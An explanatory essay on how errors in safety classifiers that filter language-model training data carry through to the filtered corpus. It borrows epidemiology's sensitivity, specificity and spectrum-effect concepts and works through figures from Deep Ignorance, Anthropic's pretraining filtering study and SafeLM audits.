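# Error propagation when imperfect safety classifiers curate the training data of other models

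## What happens when one model chooses another model's training data?

Training data filtering is the removal of items from a dataset before a machine learning model learns from it. Developers filter out duplicates, spam and personal data, among other things. A safety filter is a classifier (a model that sorts items into classes) or a word list used to exclude items considered harmful, such as text that would help someone make a biological weapon. The trained model, usually much larger than the classifier, learns from what remains.

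Safety filters let some harmful items through and remove some harmless ones. A model trained on the filtered data therefore learns from some material the developer meant to withhold and misses some that would have done no harm. How much this matters depends on how many errors the filter makes and how they affect the trained model. Epidemiologists have worked for decades on how to estimate the number of errors, because screening tests for disease make the same two kinds of error. The effect on the trained model has to be measured by experiment.

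### From the corpus to the trained model

Developers train a large language model on a corpus, a body of text they gather mostly from the web, along with code and licensed archives. The model learns by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training text for that model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion for the pretraining of Beam, whose weights anyone can download.

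The basic way for one model to choose another's training data is to filter the corpus before training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to score each document in a corpus for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They removed every document that scored above a chosen threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Lowering the threshold removes more harmful text, but it also removes more harmless text.

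Filtering shrinks a dataset, so researchers who want a fair comparison have to make up for the removed text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that it held as many examples as the unfiltered one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text that might be relevant to weapons, then trained their models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining documents. Both methods are still subject to the filter's errors. The extra documents from the pool have passed the same filter, so they include some it should have removed, and a second pass can show the model a missed document again.

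Developers can filter data at several stages of training. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus. Annealing, or midtraining, is a shorter stage in which developers refresh the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and raise the proportion of high-quality and specialised text. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach particular behaviour, such as answering questions or refusing dangerous requests. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for both stages they ran, pretraining (500 billion tokens) and annealing (50 billion).

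At the fine-tuning stage, the training data often consists of answers written by another model. For Beam, Reflection AI had a model produce several candidate answers to each request, and a second model, acting as a judge, discarded those that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Like the classifier that screens web pages, the judge is a filter, and the answers it wrongly accepts become training data.

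### Why the filter is small

A filter for pretraining data must process every document. O'Brien and colleagues note that modern corpora contain at least hundreds of millions of documents. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, a research organisation that took part in the same project, puts the project's own count at over 400 million.

A common approximation counts two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token a model reads, and six for each token it trains on. A filter as large as the trained model would therefore add about a third to the computation used for training if it read the same text. To add no more than 1%, a filter that reads everything can have at most about 3% as many parameters as the trained model, or roughly 200 million for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, the size that O'Brien and colleagues used. They saved computation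 by screening documents with a word list first and sending only the ones it caught to a classifier. This filtering used an estimated 0.83% of the computation spent on training.

Chen and colleagues ran into the same limit. They compared several ways of detecting CBRN content and ranked them by F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of harmful items a filter flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. In the best method, which scored 0.96, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, a written definition of the harmful content and asked it to flag violations. A far smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the entire corpus, so they used the small model instead. A classifier that looks only at words and pairs of words costs orders of magnitude less than even the small model, and matching a list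 of names costs the least.

The gap of 0.02 looks modest, but it comes from synthetic test documents, and the difference between the two methods may not be the same on real web pages. More generally, the filter will usually be worse at interpreting text than the model trained on the data it selects.

### Counting the errors

Every item in a corpus falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the filter removed it and whether it should have. Epidemiologists set these out in a two-by-two table. In an example corpus of 100,000 documents, 1,000 are target material, meaning documents the filter is supposed to remove. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

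| | Target material | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter removes | 900 (true positives) | 4,950 (false positives) | 5,850 |
| Filter keeps | 100 (false negatives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Five quantities follow from the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all items, before filtering, that are target material. Here it is 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%.
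- Sensitivity is the share of target material that the filter flags: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Machine learning researchers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that the filter leaves alone: 94,050 out of 99,000, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are target material: 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%. Epidemiologists call it positive predictive value.
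- Residual contamination is the share of the kept data that is target material: 100 out of 94,150, or about 0.11%.

Sensitivity and specificity each describe one column of the table, so they do not depend directly on how common the target material is. Precision and residual contamination each describe a row, which mixes the two columns, and so they change with prevalence. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula for negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. Residual contamination is one minus that value. With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*:

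residual contamination = *p*(1 − *Se*) / [*p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)*Sp*]

When target material is rare, the contaminated share of the filtered data is close to *p*(1 − *Se*)/*Sp*. In the example, the filter cuts contamination roughly tenfold, from 1% to 0.11%, almost entirely because of its sensitivity. Specificity mainly determines how much harmless text is lost. Lower specificity also raises contamination slightly, because removing harmless documents makes the missed target documents a larger share of what remains.

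Percentages can make a filter look better than it is. The kept data in the example are 99.9% free of target material, but the raw corpus was already 99% free of it. About five of every six documents the filter removed were harmless. On a corpus of 400 million documents, a filter with the same error rates would leave 400,000 harmful documents in the training set and remove 19.8 million harmless ones.

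### The clinic and the blood bank

The table comes from medicine, where the people who test positive get most of the attention. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate it with a test for prostate cancer based on PSA density, which is the blood level of the protein PSA divided by the volume of the prostate. All 2,162 men in the data had had a biopsy, so their true condition was known. At the chosen cutoff, the test flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it, so its specificity was only 16%.

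A clinic can use such a test because the men it flags go on to have a biopsy. The biopsy is unpleasant, but it clears the 1,400 flagged men who don't have cancer, so nobody treats them for it. The test is meant to spare the other men a biopsy, and only 10 of the 273 who tested negative had cancer.

Suppose the same figures described a safety filter. All 1,889 flagged items would be removed, including 1,400 harmless ones, with no follow-up test like a biopsy to identify and restore the harmless ones. The trained model would learn from the 273 that tested negative, of which 10, or 3.7%, would be target material. This share, the residual contamination, is what matters for the trained model, while a patient with a positive result wants to know the test's precision. A missed document also produces no sign of the error, whereas a patient the test missed may return with symptoms.

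Screening donated blood is the closer parallel. A blood service tests each donation for infections, withholds the units that test positive and releases the rest for transfusion. Missed infections put the recipient at risk. False positives don't harm the recipient directly, but they shrink the supply, and they could shrink it unevenly if the test reacted more often to some donors' blood than to others'. The parallel is weaker for dose. A patient receives a few units, and one infected unit may be enough to cause disease. A model trains on the whole accepted supply, harmful and harmless together, and one bad document among millions may or may not affect it. Only training experiments can establish the dose-response curve, which shows how some measured property of the trained model changes with the amount of contamination left in the data.

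### What developers disclose

Filling in the table for a commercial model would require at least an estimate of prevalence and the filter's error rates on the real corpus. Developers publish very little of this information. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how well the filtering worked.

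OpenAI is a typical case. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists the material that its classifiers target, including hateful content, violence and CBRN information, and describes filtering as an additional layer of defence, with most of the effective measures coming after pretraining. A year later, OpenAI reused the CBRN filters for two models with downloadable weights. The passage on pretraining data in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records the reuse but gives neither error rates nor the amount of data removed. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports that OpenAI also roughly halved several biology-related datasets, which reduced biology text in general, beyond whatever the filters removed. Error rates measured on one corpus may not hold for a later one, and the model card does not address whether the filters were as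 accurate on the new data.

The 2026 documents are no more specific about errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also has one sentence, which lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods but does not specify what the classifiers detect. Reflection AI filtered personal data and sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of Beam's corpus, and left tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

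Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training content, which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, includes details about the removal of illegal content. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, refers to safety filtering in general terms and gives pornographic, violent and child sexual abuse material as examples. Neither company gave an error rate, and this part of the form requests only a general description. Much of the science relevant to weapons is legal to publish, so a question about illegal content does not cover it.

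Chen and colleagues went further than any of these documents, though they were reporting an experiment and not the data behind a released model. Their figures are still not enough to fill in the table, because an F1 score depends on the share of target material in the test set. The invented filter above would score 0.92 on a test set that was half target material and 0.26 on its own corpus, where the share is 1%. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This is evidence about precision, but not about how much the classifier missed, because the misses are all among the documents it did not flag.

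EleutherAI attributes the companies' reticence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. It has less reason to withhold information, and the *Deep Ignorance* project released its filtering code and models and reported the share of documents each filter removed.

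## How much harmful text gets through, and how much harmless text is lost?

Developers can easily count the documents a filter removes. Finding out how many of those were harmful, or how many harmful documents remain, takes a large labelled sample. But developers can calculate both numbers if they know the prevalence of harmful documents and the filter's sensitivity and specificity.

### From error rates to the filtered corpus

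Suppose a corpus has *N* documents and a share *p* of them is target material. The filter removes a fraction *Se* of the *Np* target documents. It also removes a fraction 1 − *Sp* of the *N*(1 − *p*) harmless ones. Adding the two and dividing by *N* gives the share of the corpus that the filter removes:

share removed = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

Precision is the part of this share that consists of target material:

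precision = *p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)]

Dividing the target documents that the filter missed by all the documents it kept gives the previous section's formula for residual contamination.

Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, gave doctors the equivalent formulas and applied them to a study of liver scans in which 75% of the patients had an abnormal liver. Of the 263 abnormal scans, 231 were right (88%), and of the 81 normal scans, 27 were wrong (33%). If only 25% of patients had an abnormal liver, 45% of the same test's abnormal results would be right and only 5% of its normal results would be wrong. As a condition becomes rarer, a positive result becomes less likely to be right and a negative result more likely to be.

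People often confuse sensitivity with precision. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the PSA blood test, which is positive in about 86% of men with prostate cancer. This doesn't mean that 86% of men who test positive have cancer. Similarly, if a filter catches 98% of target material, most of the text it removes may still be harmless.

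### The odds form

The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds of harm are the number of target documents divided by the number of harmless ones, so a prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Filtering multiplies the number of target documents by 1 − *Se* and the number of harmless documents by *Sp*. Therefore:

odds of harm after filtering = odds of harm before filtering × (1 − *Se*)/*Sp*

Epidemiologists call the multiplier the negative likelihood ratio. Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, note that likelihood ratios, unlike predictive values, do not change with prevalence. They prefer the inverse of this ratio because they want the odds that a patient is healthy. The usual form is more convenient for a filter. When target material is rare, odds and shares are almost equal, so the multiplier is roughly the fraction of the original contamination that survives.

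The invented filter from the previous section has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Its multiplier is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, so it reduces the odds that a document is harmful from 1:99 to about 1:940. A filter that discarded half the corpus at random would have a sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, so its multiplier would be 1. It would remove half the harmful documents, but the remaining data would be just as contaminated.

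### What rarity does

The table below applies the invented filter to corpora of 100,000 documents that differ only in prevalence.

| Prevalence | Target documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Target documents missed | Residual contamination |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 100 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 10 | 0.011% |

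Precision falls sharply when target material is rare because the filter's mistaken removals come from a much larger pool than its correct ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, there are 999 harmless documents for every target document, so a filter that wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents removes about 50 of them for each target document in the corpus. If target material became rarer still, the filter would continue to remove about 5,000 harmless documents from a corpus of 100,000, but it would find fewer target documents.

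Residual contamination is lower when harmful documents are rarer because there are fewer of them to miss. The filter misses a tenth of the harmful documents in every row, so it is no better at catching them when prevalence is low.

The rarer the target, the more false positives a more sensitive but less specific test also adds for each extra case it finds. Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. The first had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, and the second had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. They calculated what would happen if a country switched from the first test to the second. Each additional infection found would come with 1.5 additional false positives in Ivory Coast, where about 55% of people were infected, and 37.7 in the United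 States, where under 5% were.

The number of extra false positives per extra true positive is the loss of specificity divided by the gain in sensitivity, times (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the prevalence. If two safety filters differed in the same way as the tuberculosis tests, switching to the more sensitive one at a prevalence of 1% would remove about 184 more harmless documents for each additional target document. At 0.1%, it would remove about 1,855. Bentley and colleagues conclude that the test should be more specific where the disease is rarer, because false positives lead to needless treatment. That advice may not carry over to filtering, where a false positive removes one document that the developer may be able to do without.

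### Counts and shares

The number of target documents that reach the training set is *Np*(1 − *Se*). This number doesn't depend on specificity, because mistakes about harmless documents don't change how many harmful ones get through. In the example with 1% prevalence, the filter misses 100 target documents, and it would still miss 100 if its specificity fell from 95% to 50%. However, the kept data would shrink from 94,150 documents to 49,600, so residual contamination would rise from 0.11% to 0.20%.

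If the new text resembles the old, doubling the corpus doubles the number of harmful documents the filter misses but leaves residual contamination unchanged. The same filter can therefore look better or worse depending on which measure is reported.

Specificity can indirectly affect the number of missed target documents if the developer replaces the removed text, as Chen and colleagues did. To keep 100,000 documents after filtering, the developer in the example would need to start with about 106,000, and the filter would miss about 106 target documents instead of 100. With a specificity of 50%, the developer would need to start with about 202,000, and the filter would miss about 202 target documents.

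### The word list in Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* gives enough detail to try the calculation on a real filter. O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, biology that is not dangerous in itself but is related to the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. They took their examples from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of such knowledge. Its makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers that contain the knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

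The first stage of the filter is a word list. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the target papers to Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model from Meta, and asked it to extract scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text. They then had the same model check whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, to remove terms that were too common in the general biology papers, they kept only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the target papers.

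This left 6,178 terms. A random sample of 100 that they published includes specialised entries such as "env glycosylation" and "subgenus sarbecovirus", but also "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". The sample contains "coronaviruses" even though they had instructed Llama to leave out "coronavirus" because the pandemic had made the word common. The list flags any document that contains two or more of its terms.

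The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 documents, including many scientific papers from the WMDP collections and ordinary web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B. To make the examples more varied, they had another model rewrite some of the biology papers as lectures, articles and exams. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and gives each chunk a score between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter removes the whole document. This very low threshold removed about 5% of the annealing data.

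O'Brien and colleagues used the word list alone to filter the pretraining data for the two main filtered models in their study. They used the classifier to review flagged documents for only one of these models, and only at the annealing stage. They describe both designs as erring towards removing too much, to minimise false negatives.

### Reconstructing the list's precision

The pretraining corpus was DCLM, a collection of English web text, with duplicates removed. It contained 409,935,485 documents, and the list flagged 8.42% of them. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how many of the flagged documents were target material, because labelling so much text would have been a large task. But the web pages they used to train and test the classifier make an estimate possible. These were about 75,000 DCLM documents that the list had flagged, and Llama 3.3 70B had judged whether each one was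 target material. The paper gives the counts in three parts, for training, validation and testing. Adding them up gives a precision on web text that the paper does not report:

- Target material: 6,485 + 1,026 + 1,027 = 8,538 documents
- Harmless: 53,051 + 6,639 + 6,637 = 66,327 documents
- Precision: 8,538 / (8,538 + 66,327) = 11.4%

Applying this precision to the whole corpus gives an estimate of what the list removed:

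- All documents removed: 8.42% of 409,935,485 = 34.5 million
- Target material removed: 11.4% of 34.5 million = 3.9 million
- Harmless documents removed: 34.5 million − 3.9 million = 30.6 million

By this reconstruction, the list removed nearly eight harmless documents for every target document.

The estimate assumes that the labelled documents are representative of everything the list flagged. If O'Brien and colleagues drew them at random, the sample is large enough that chance would shift the precision by only about a quarter of a percentage point. However, they don't explain how they chose the documents.

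Another of their models offers a rough check. For this one, they ran the classifier on every flagged document in the pretraining corpus and removed only those that scored above 0.5, which made up 0.94% of the corpus. The labelled sample implies almost the same figure, 0.96% (11.4% of 8.42%). The agreement suggests that the sample was fairly typical of the flagged documents, but it is weak evidence that the labels were right, because the classifier had learned partly from those labels.

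The estimate also assumes that Llama's labels are correct. O'Brien and colleagues told it to count borderline text as target material and to lean towards counting technical text about COVID-19 as well. A stricter labeller would probably have found fewer target documents, which would make the precision lower than 11%. Llama may also have missed some target documents, which would make the precision higher. Even if the true precision were twice as high, the list would still have removed more than 26 million harmless documents.

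O'Brien and colleagues think their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They printed a few of the documents that the two stages together removed from the annealing data, including a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code from reverse engineering. Filtering with the list alone removed even more text. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that losing so much harmless text did little to lower most benchmark scores, and they expect better filters to remove far less.

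These figures count documents, so the share of text lost may differ. A long document has more chances to contain two listed terms, so the list may have removed more than 8.42% of the words. Correctly flagged documents also contain some harmless text. In an experiment on medical text, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that only about half the tokens in documents flagged by a classifier were medical.

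### The same list with a rarer target

A developer who wanted to remove only text directly useful for making a weapon would be looking for something much rarer than biothreat proxy knowledge, which is a broad category. The reconstruction can show how that rarity alone would change the word list's results if its error rates stayed the same.

This calculation requires the list's sensitivity and specificity. The list caught about 98% of target material in tests, but that figure comes mostly from scientific papers and their rewrites, and the list may have missed more on the web. If it also caught 98% there, the 3.9 million target documents it removed came from a total of about 4.0 million, a prevalence of 0.98%. The other 405.9 million documents were harmless, and the list removed 30.6 million of them, or 7.5%, so its specificity was about 92.5%. The table compares these results with those for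 a prevalence of 0.1%.

| | Prevalence 0.98% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Documents removed | 34.5 million | 31.3 million |
| Harmless documents removed | 30.6 million | 30.9 million |
| Target documents removed | 3.9 million | 0.4 million |
| Precision | 11.4% | 1.3% |
| Target documents missed | 72,000 | 7,300 |
| Residual contamination | 0.019% | 0.0019% |

The list would remove about as much harmless text as before but only a tenth as much target material, so it would remove about 77 harmless documents for each target document instead of nearly eight. In both columns, the list would multiply the odds of harm by about 0.019, cutting contamination roughly fiftyfold.

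### Why the published precision is higher

O'Brien and colleagues published two precision figures for the word list, both far above 11%. Precision was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and their rewrites, and 44% when they added web pages that Llama had labelled. Judging by the counts they give for their data, target material made up roughly 43% of the first set and 36% of the second, so a filter that removed every document would have had those same precisions.

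Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test a diagnostic method on a group in which the disease is unusually common. In *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020) advise against taking predictive values directly from such studies. They recommend calculating these values from the study's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence in the population where the test will be used.

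This correction goes too far for the word list. The published figures for the test set with web pages imply a specificity of about 31%. At a prevalence of 0.98%, the formulas would give a precision of about 1.4%, and the list would have removed around 70% of the corpus, but it actually removed 8.42%. The list wrongly flagged a much smaller share of harmless documents on the web than in its tests, where the harmless documents were mostly biology papers or web pages that the list had already flagged.

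## Why does a filter behave differently on the corpus than in its tests?

If target material is rarer in the corpus than in the test set, a filter's precision falls even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A spectrum effect is a change in sensitivity or specificity caused by a different mix of documents within each class. For example, a filter has higher specificity on the corpus than on the test set if a larger share of the corpus's harmless documents are easy to tell apart from target material.

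Suppose a filter wrongly flags 40% of harmless virology papers and 1% of all other harmless documents. If the developer tests it only on virology papers, its specificity is 60%. On a corpus where virology papers make up 2% of the harmless documents, it wrongly flags 1.8% of them, so its specificity is 98.2%. The filter is the same in both cases, and prevalence doesn't enter the calculation. Specificity is an average over the kinds of harmless document, weighted by each kind's share (*w*) of the total:

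specificity = *w*₁ × *Sp*₁ + *w*₂ × *Sp*₂ + …

Sensitivity is likewise a weighted average over the kinds of target material. The formulas for precision and residual contamination take sensitivity and specificity as given, so they can correct for a change in prevalence but not for a change in these weights.

### Errors gather near the cut

The idea goes back to *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), in which Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a medical test can look better than it is if the study's patients, sick or healthy, cover too narrow a range. Their examples included carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Both tests caused early optimism and then disillusionment, which Ransohoff and Feinstein thought better studies might have prevented.

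*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the effect arises. Many diagnoses apply a yes-or-no threshold to a continuous trait. For example, a person has diabetes if their fasting blood glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L. Any test estimates the trait with some error. A small error is enough to misclassify someone whose true value is 6.9, while only a very large one would misclassify someone at 4. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many people are close to the threshold.

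Usher-Smith and colleagues first simulated shifting a whole population's distribution up or down while keeping the threshold fixed. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, because the few people still above the threshold were mostly just above it, while most healthy people were now well below. Sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. They then simulated a population whose distribution had two separate peaks, so that fewer people were near the threshold. When 20% of people had the disease, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99% in this population, compared with 85% and 95% in the first. Prevalence was the same in both, so the difference came entirely from the shape of the distribution.

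A study that compares obviously ill patients with healthy people from elsewhere resembles the population with two humps. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from one hospital clinic and 60 uninfected patients from another, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the general population, where 10% of people are infected, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity is 92%. A doctor who relied on the hospital figures would expect 78% of positive results in the general population to be correct, but only 50% would be.

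If these figures described a safety filter, the error in residual contamination would be much larger. Someone using the hospital figures would predict that 0.34% of the kept data is target material, but the population figures give 3.3%, nearly ten times as much.

In *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018) simulated a quick cholesterol test with practically the same measurement error in two samples. The test classified 95% of people correctly when cholesterol values were widely spread, but 83% when most values were close to the cutoff. The negative likelihood ratio, which stays constant if only prevalence changes, rose from 0.05 to 0.2. The same increase in a filter would leave four times as much of the original contamination in the data.

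Petraco and colleagues also plotted accuracy for each band of cholesterol values. Accuracy was near 100% at the extremes and around 50% at the cutoff, and the V-shaped plot was almost identical in the two samples. Anyone who knows how cholesterol is distributed in a new population can use the plot to predict the test's accuracy there. A developer could similarly measure a filter's errors separately on blatant, borderline and clearly harmless documents and weight them by each kind's share of the corpus, but developers rarely have an estimate of those shares.

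### The size of the effect in medicine

Real tests show differences as large as the simulated ones. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, studied how *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, was diagnosed in people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. The same experienced pathologists examined stomach samples from both groups under a microscope, with a DNA test as the reference standard. The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese group (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican group (66.3%).

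Lunet and colleagues think the likely reason for the gap is that the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria. Among infections that both methods detected, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique and 5.0% in Portugal. A difference in prevalence can hardly explain the gap, since the DNA test found infection in more than 90% of both groups.

*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) analysed cervical smear results from 1,781 women, all of whom also had a reference-standard examination. Among women attending routine screening, the smear test's sensitivity was 70% and its specificity was 94%. Among women referred to a clinic after earlier abnormal smears, sensitivity was 93% and specificity was 60%.

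Some of this difference came from the people reading the smears. When pathologists read them without knowing the patient's history, the figures were 75% and 92% for screening, and 89% and 77% for the clinic. The blind readings are a better guide to how a filter might behave, because a filter that receives only the text has no information about its source.

Only some tests show such differences. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, each pooling many studies of the same test. About one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose. Between the lowest and highest prevalence within a single meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 points. Prevalence is linked to these changes only indirectly,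 because places where a disease is common often have a different mix of patients. The range is too wide to give developers a standard correction for a filter.

### The word list on papers and on the web

The word list from *Deep Ignorance* shows a large change in specificity. O'Brien and colleagues first tested it on 9,782 target documents and 12,884 harmless ones. Most of the harmless documents were general biology papers or rewrites of papers, with some texts on other subjects. The list had a sensitivity of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. They did not report its specificity, but it follows from these numbers:

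- Target documents flagged: 98.02% of 9,782 = 9,588
- All documents flagged: 9,588 / 0.5828 = 16,452
- Harmless documents flagged: 16,452 − 9,588 = 6,864
- Specificity: 1 − 6,864 / 12,884 = 46.7%

As a check, these counts imply that the list classified 68.9% of the documents correctly, and the published figure is 68.75%.

On the web corpus, the same list flagged 8.42% of all documents. Its specificity there was therefore at least about 91.6% (100% minus 8.42%), assuming that it flags target documents at least as often as it flags documents in general, which is a safe assumption. The previous section's estimate from the labelled sample was about 92.5%.

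The list therefore wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the test, but at most about one in twelve of those on the web. Papers on immunology or genetics share much of their vocabulary with papers on dangerous viruses, so many of the harmless test documents were close to the threshold for flagging, while most web pages are far from it.

Document length probably contributed too. The filter flags any document with at least two listed terms, so longer documents are more likely to be flagged. Documents in the web corpus average about 1,200 tokens, while scientific papers usually run to several thousand.

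The change in specificity helped the developers, because the list removed far less harmless text than the test result implied. The smear test also had higher specificity in routine screening than in the clinic, but its sensitivity was lower in screening.

### What the list may miss

The list's 98% sensitivity was measured on scientific papers and rewrites of them. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that relevant knowledge could also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions, and that a classifier trained only on papers might struggle with these. They rewrote the target papers in similar formats, and these rewrites made up three quarters of the target documents in the test.

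A rewritten paper is still an easy case for a word list, because it probably keeps many of the paper's technical terms. Someone asking for help on a forum may use everyday names, abbreviations or misspellings. Lecture notes may describe a procedure in short phrases that assume the students know the terms. An English list would match little in other languages beyond shared names, such as Latin species names. This mattered less for *Deep Ignorance*, whose corpus was in English, but many developers train on text in dozens of languages. The list also came from a fixed collection of papers, so it would lack the name of any virus or technique that appeared later.

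Neither of the project's test sets can show how often the list missed such documents on the web. The table shows how much the number missed would vary with the list's sensitivity, given the estimated 3.9 million target documents it caught. The first row uses the 98.2% sensitivity from the second test set, which added web pages to the papers and rewrites.

| Sensitivity on web text | Target documents missed | Residual contamination |
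|---:|---:|---:|
| 98.2% | 72,000 | 0.019% |
| 90% | 440,000 | 0.12% |
| 70% | 1.7 million | 0.45% |

The lowest figure is the sensitivity of the smear test in routine screening. It doesn't predict how the word list will perform, but if the list's sensitivity fell by as much, over 20 times as many target documents would remain in the training data as expected from its test result.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar text

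A classifier learns from examples, so it can in principle recognise harmful text that contains none of the words on a blocklist, but it may not do so on a real corpus.

Chen and colleagues made their harmful test documents by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests answer dangerous questions about weapons, and their harmless ones by having Claude answer ordinary science questions. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to classify these documents scored better than any other method. But when they added it to their small classifier as a second step, filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on questions about weapons instead of lowering it. They suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and also that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put into a simple prompt, but their experiment can't separate these explanations.

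The SafeLM classifier provides a more direct check on web text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning a small model on web pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They tested it on held-out pages from the same collection, also scored by GPT-4o-mini.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) then ran SafeLM over a different corpus, Dolma 3. SafeLM gave 1.0% of documents the top score, "severe". They had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore 975 of these, and it rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false positives included safety data sheets, source code, search-engine spam and lookups of who owns a web address. Claude also gave a lower score than SafeLM to 85% of the documents that SafeLM had scored 3, and to 98% of those it had scored 4.

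The rarity of severe documents could explain much of SafeLM's 2.7% precision, so the figure doesn't necessarily show a complete failure to generalise. SafeLM gave its top score to 1.0% of documents. If only 2.7% of those are severe, it wrongly gave that score to just under 1% of the other documents. Its specificity for that score was then about 99%, which would look excellent in a test. The change of labeller matters too, since Claude may apply "severe" only to worse material than GPT-4o-mini did. Minder and colleagues checked only documents that SafeLM had scored 3 or higher, so their audit doesn't measure its sensitivity.

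Most other recent evidence comes from guard models, which screen conversations between users and a chatbot. Many are small classifiers like those that filter training data, but they judge requests and answers instead of web pages, so their error rates may not apply to training-data filters.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) comes closest to separating the effect of harmful examples being rare from the effect of the data being unfamiliar to the classifier. It tests five classifiers on request-answer pairs, 3.6% of which were harmful. Without further training, their precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.50. Flagging pairs at random would have given a precision of 0.036, so the worst classifier was barely better than chance. After fine-tuning on examples from the same collection, their precision was between 0.58 and 0.64 when they could read the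 answer as well as the request.

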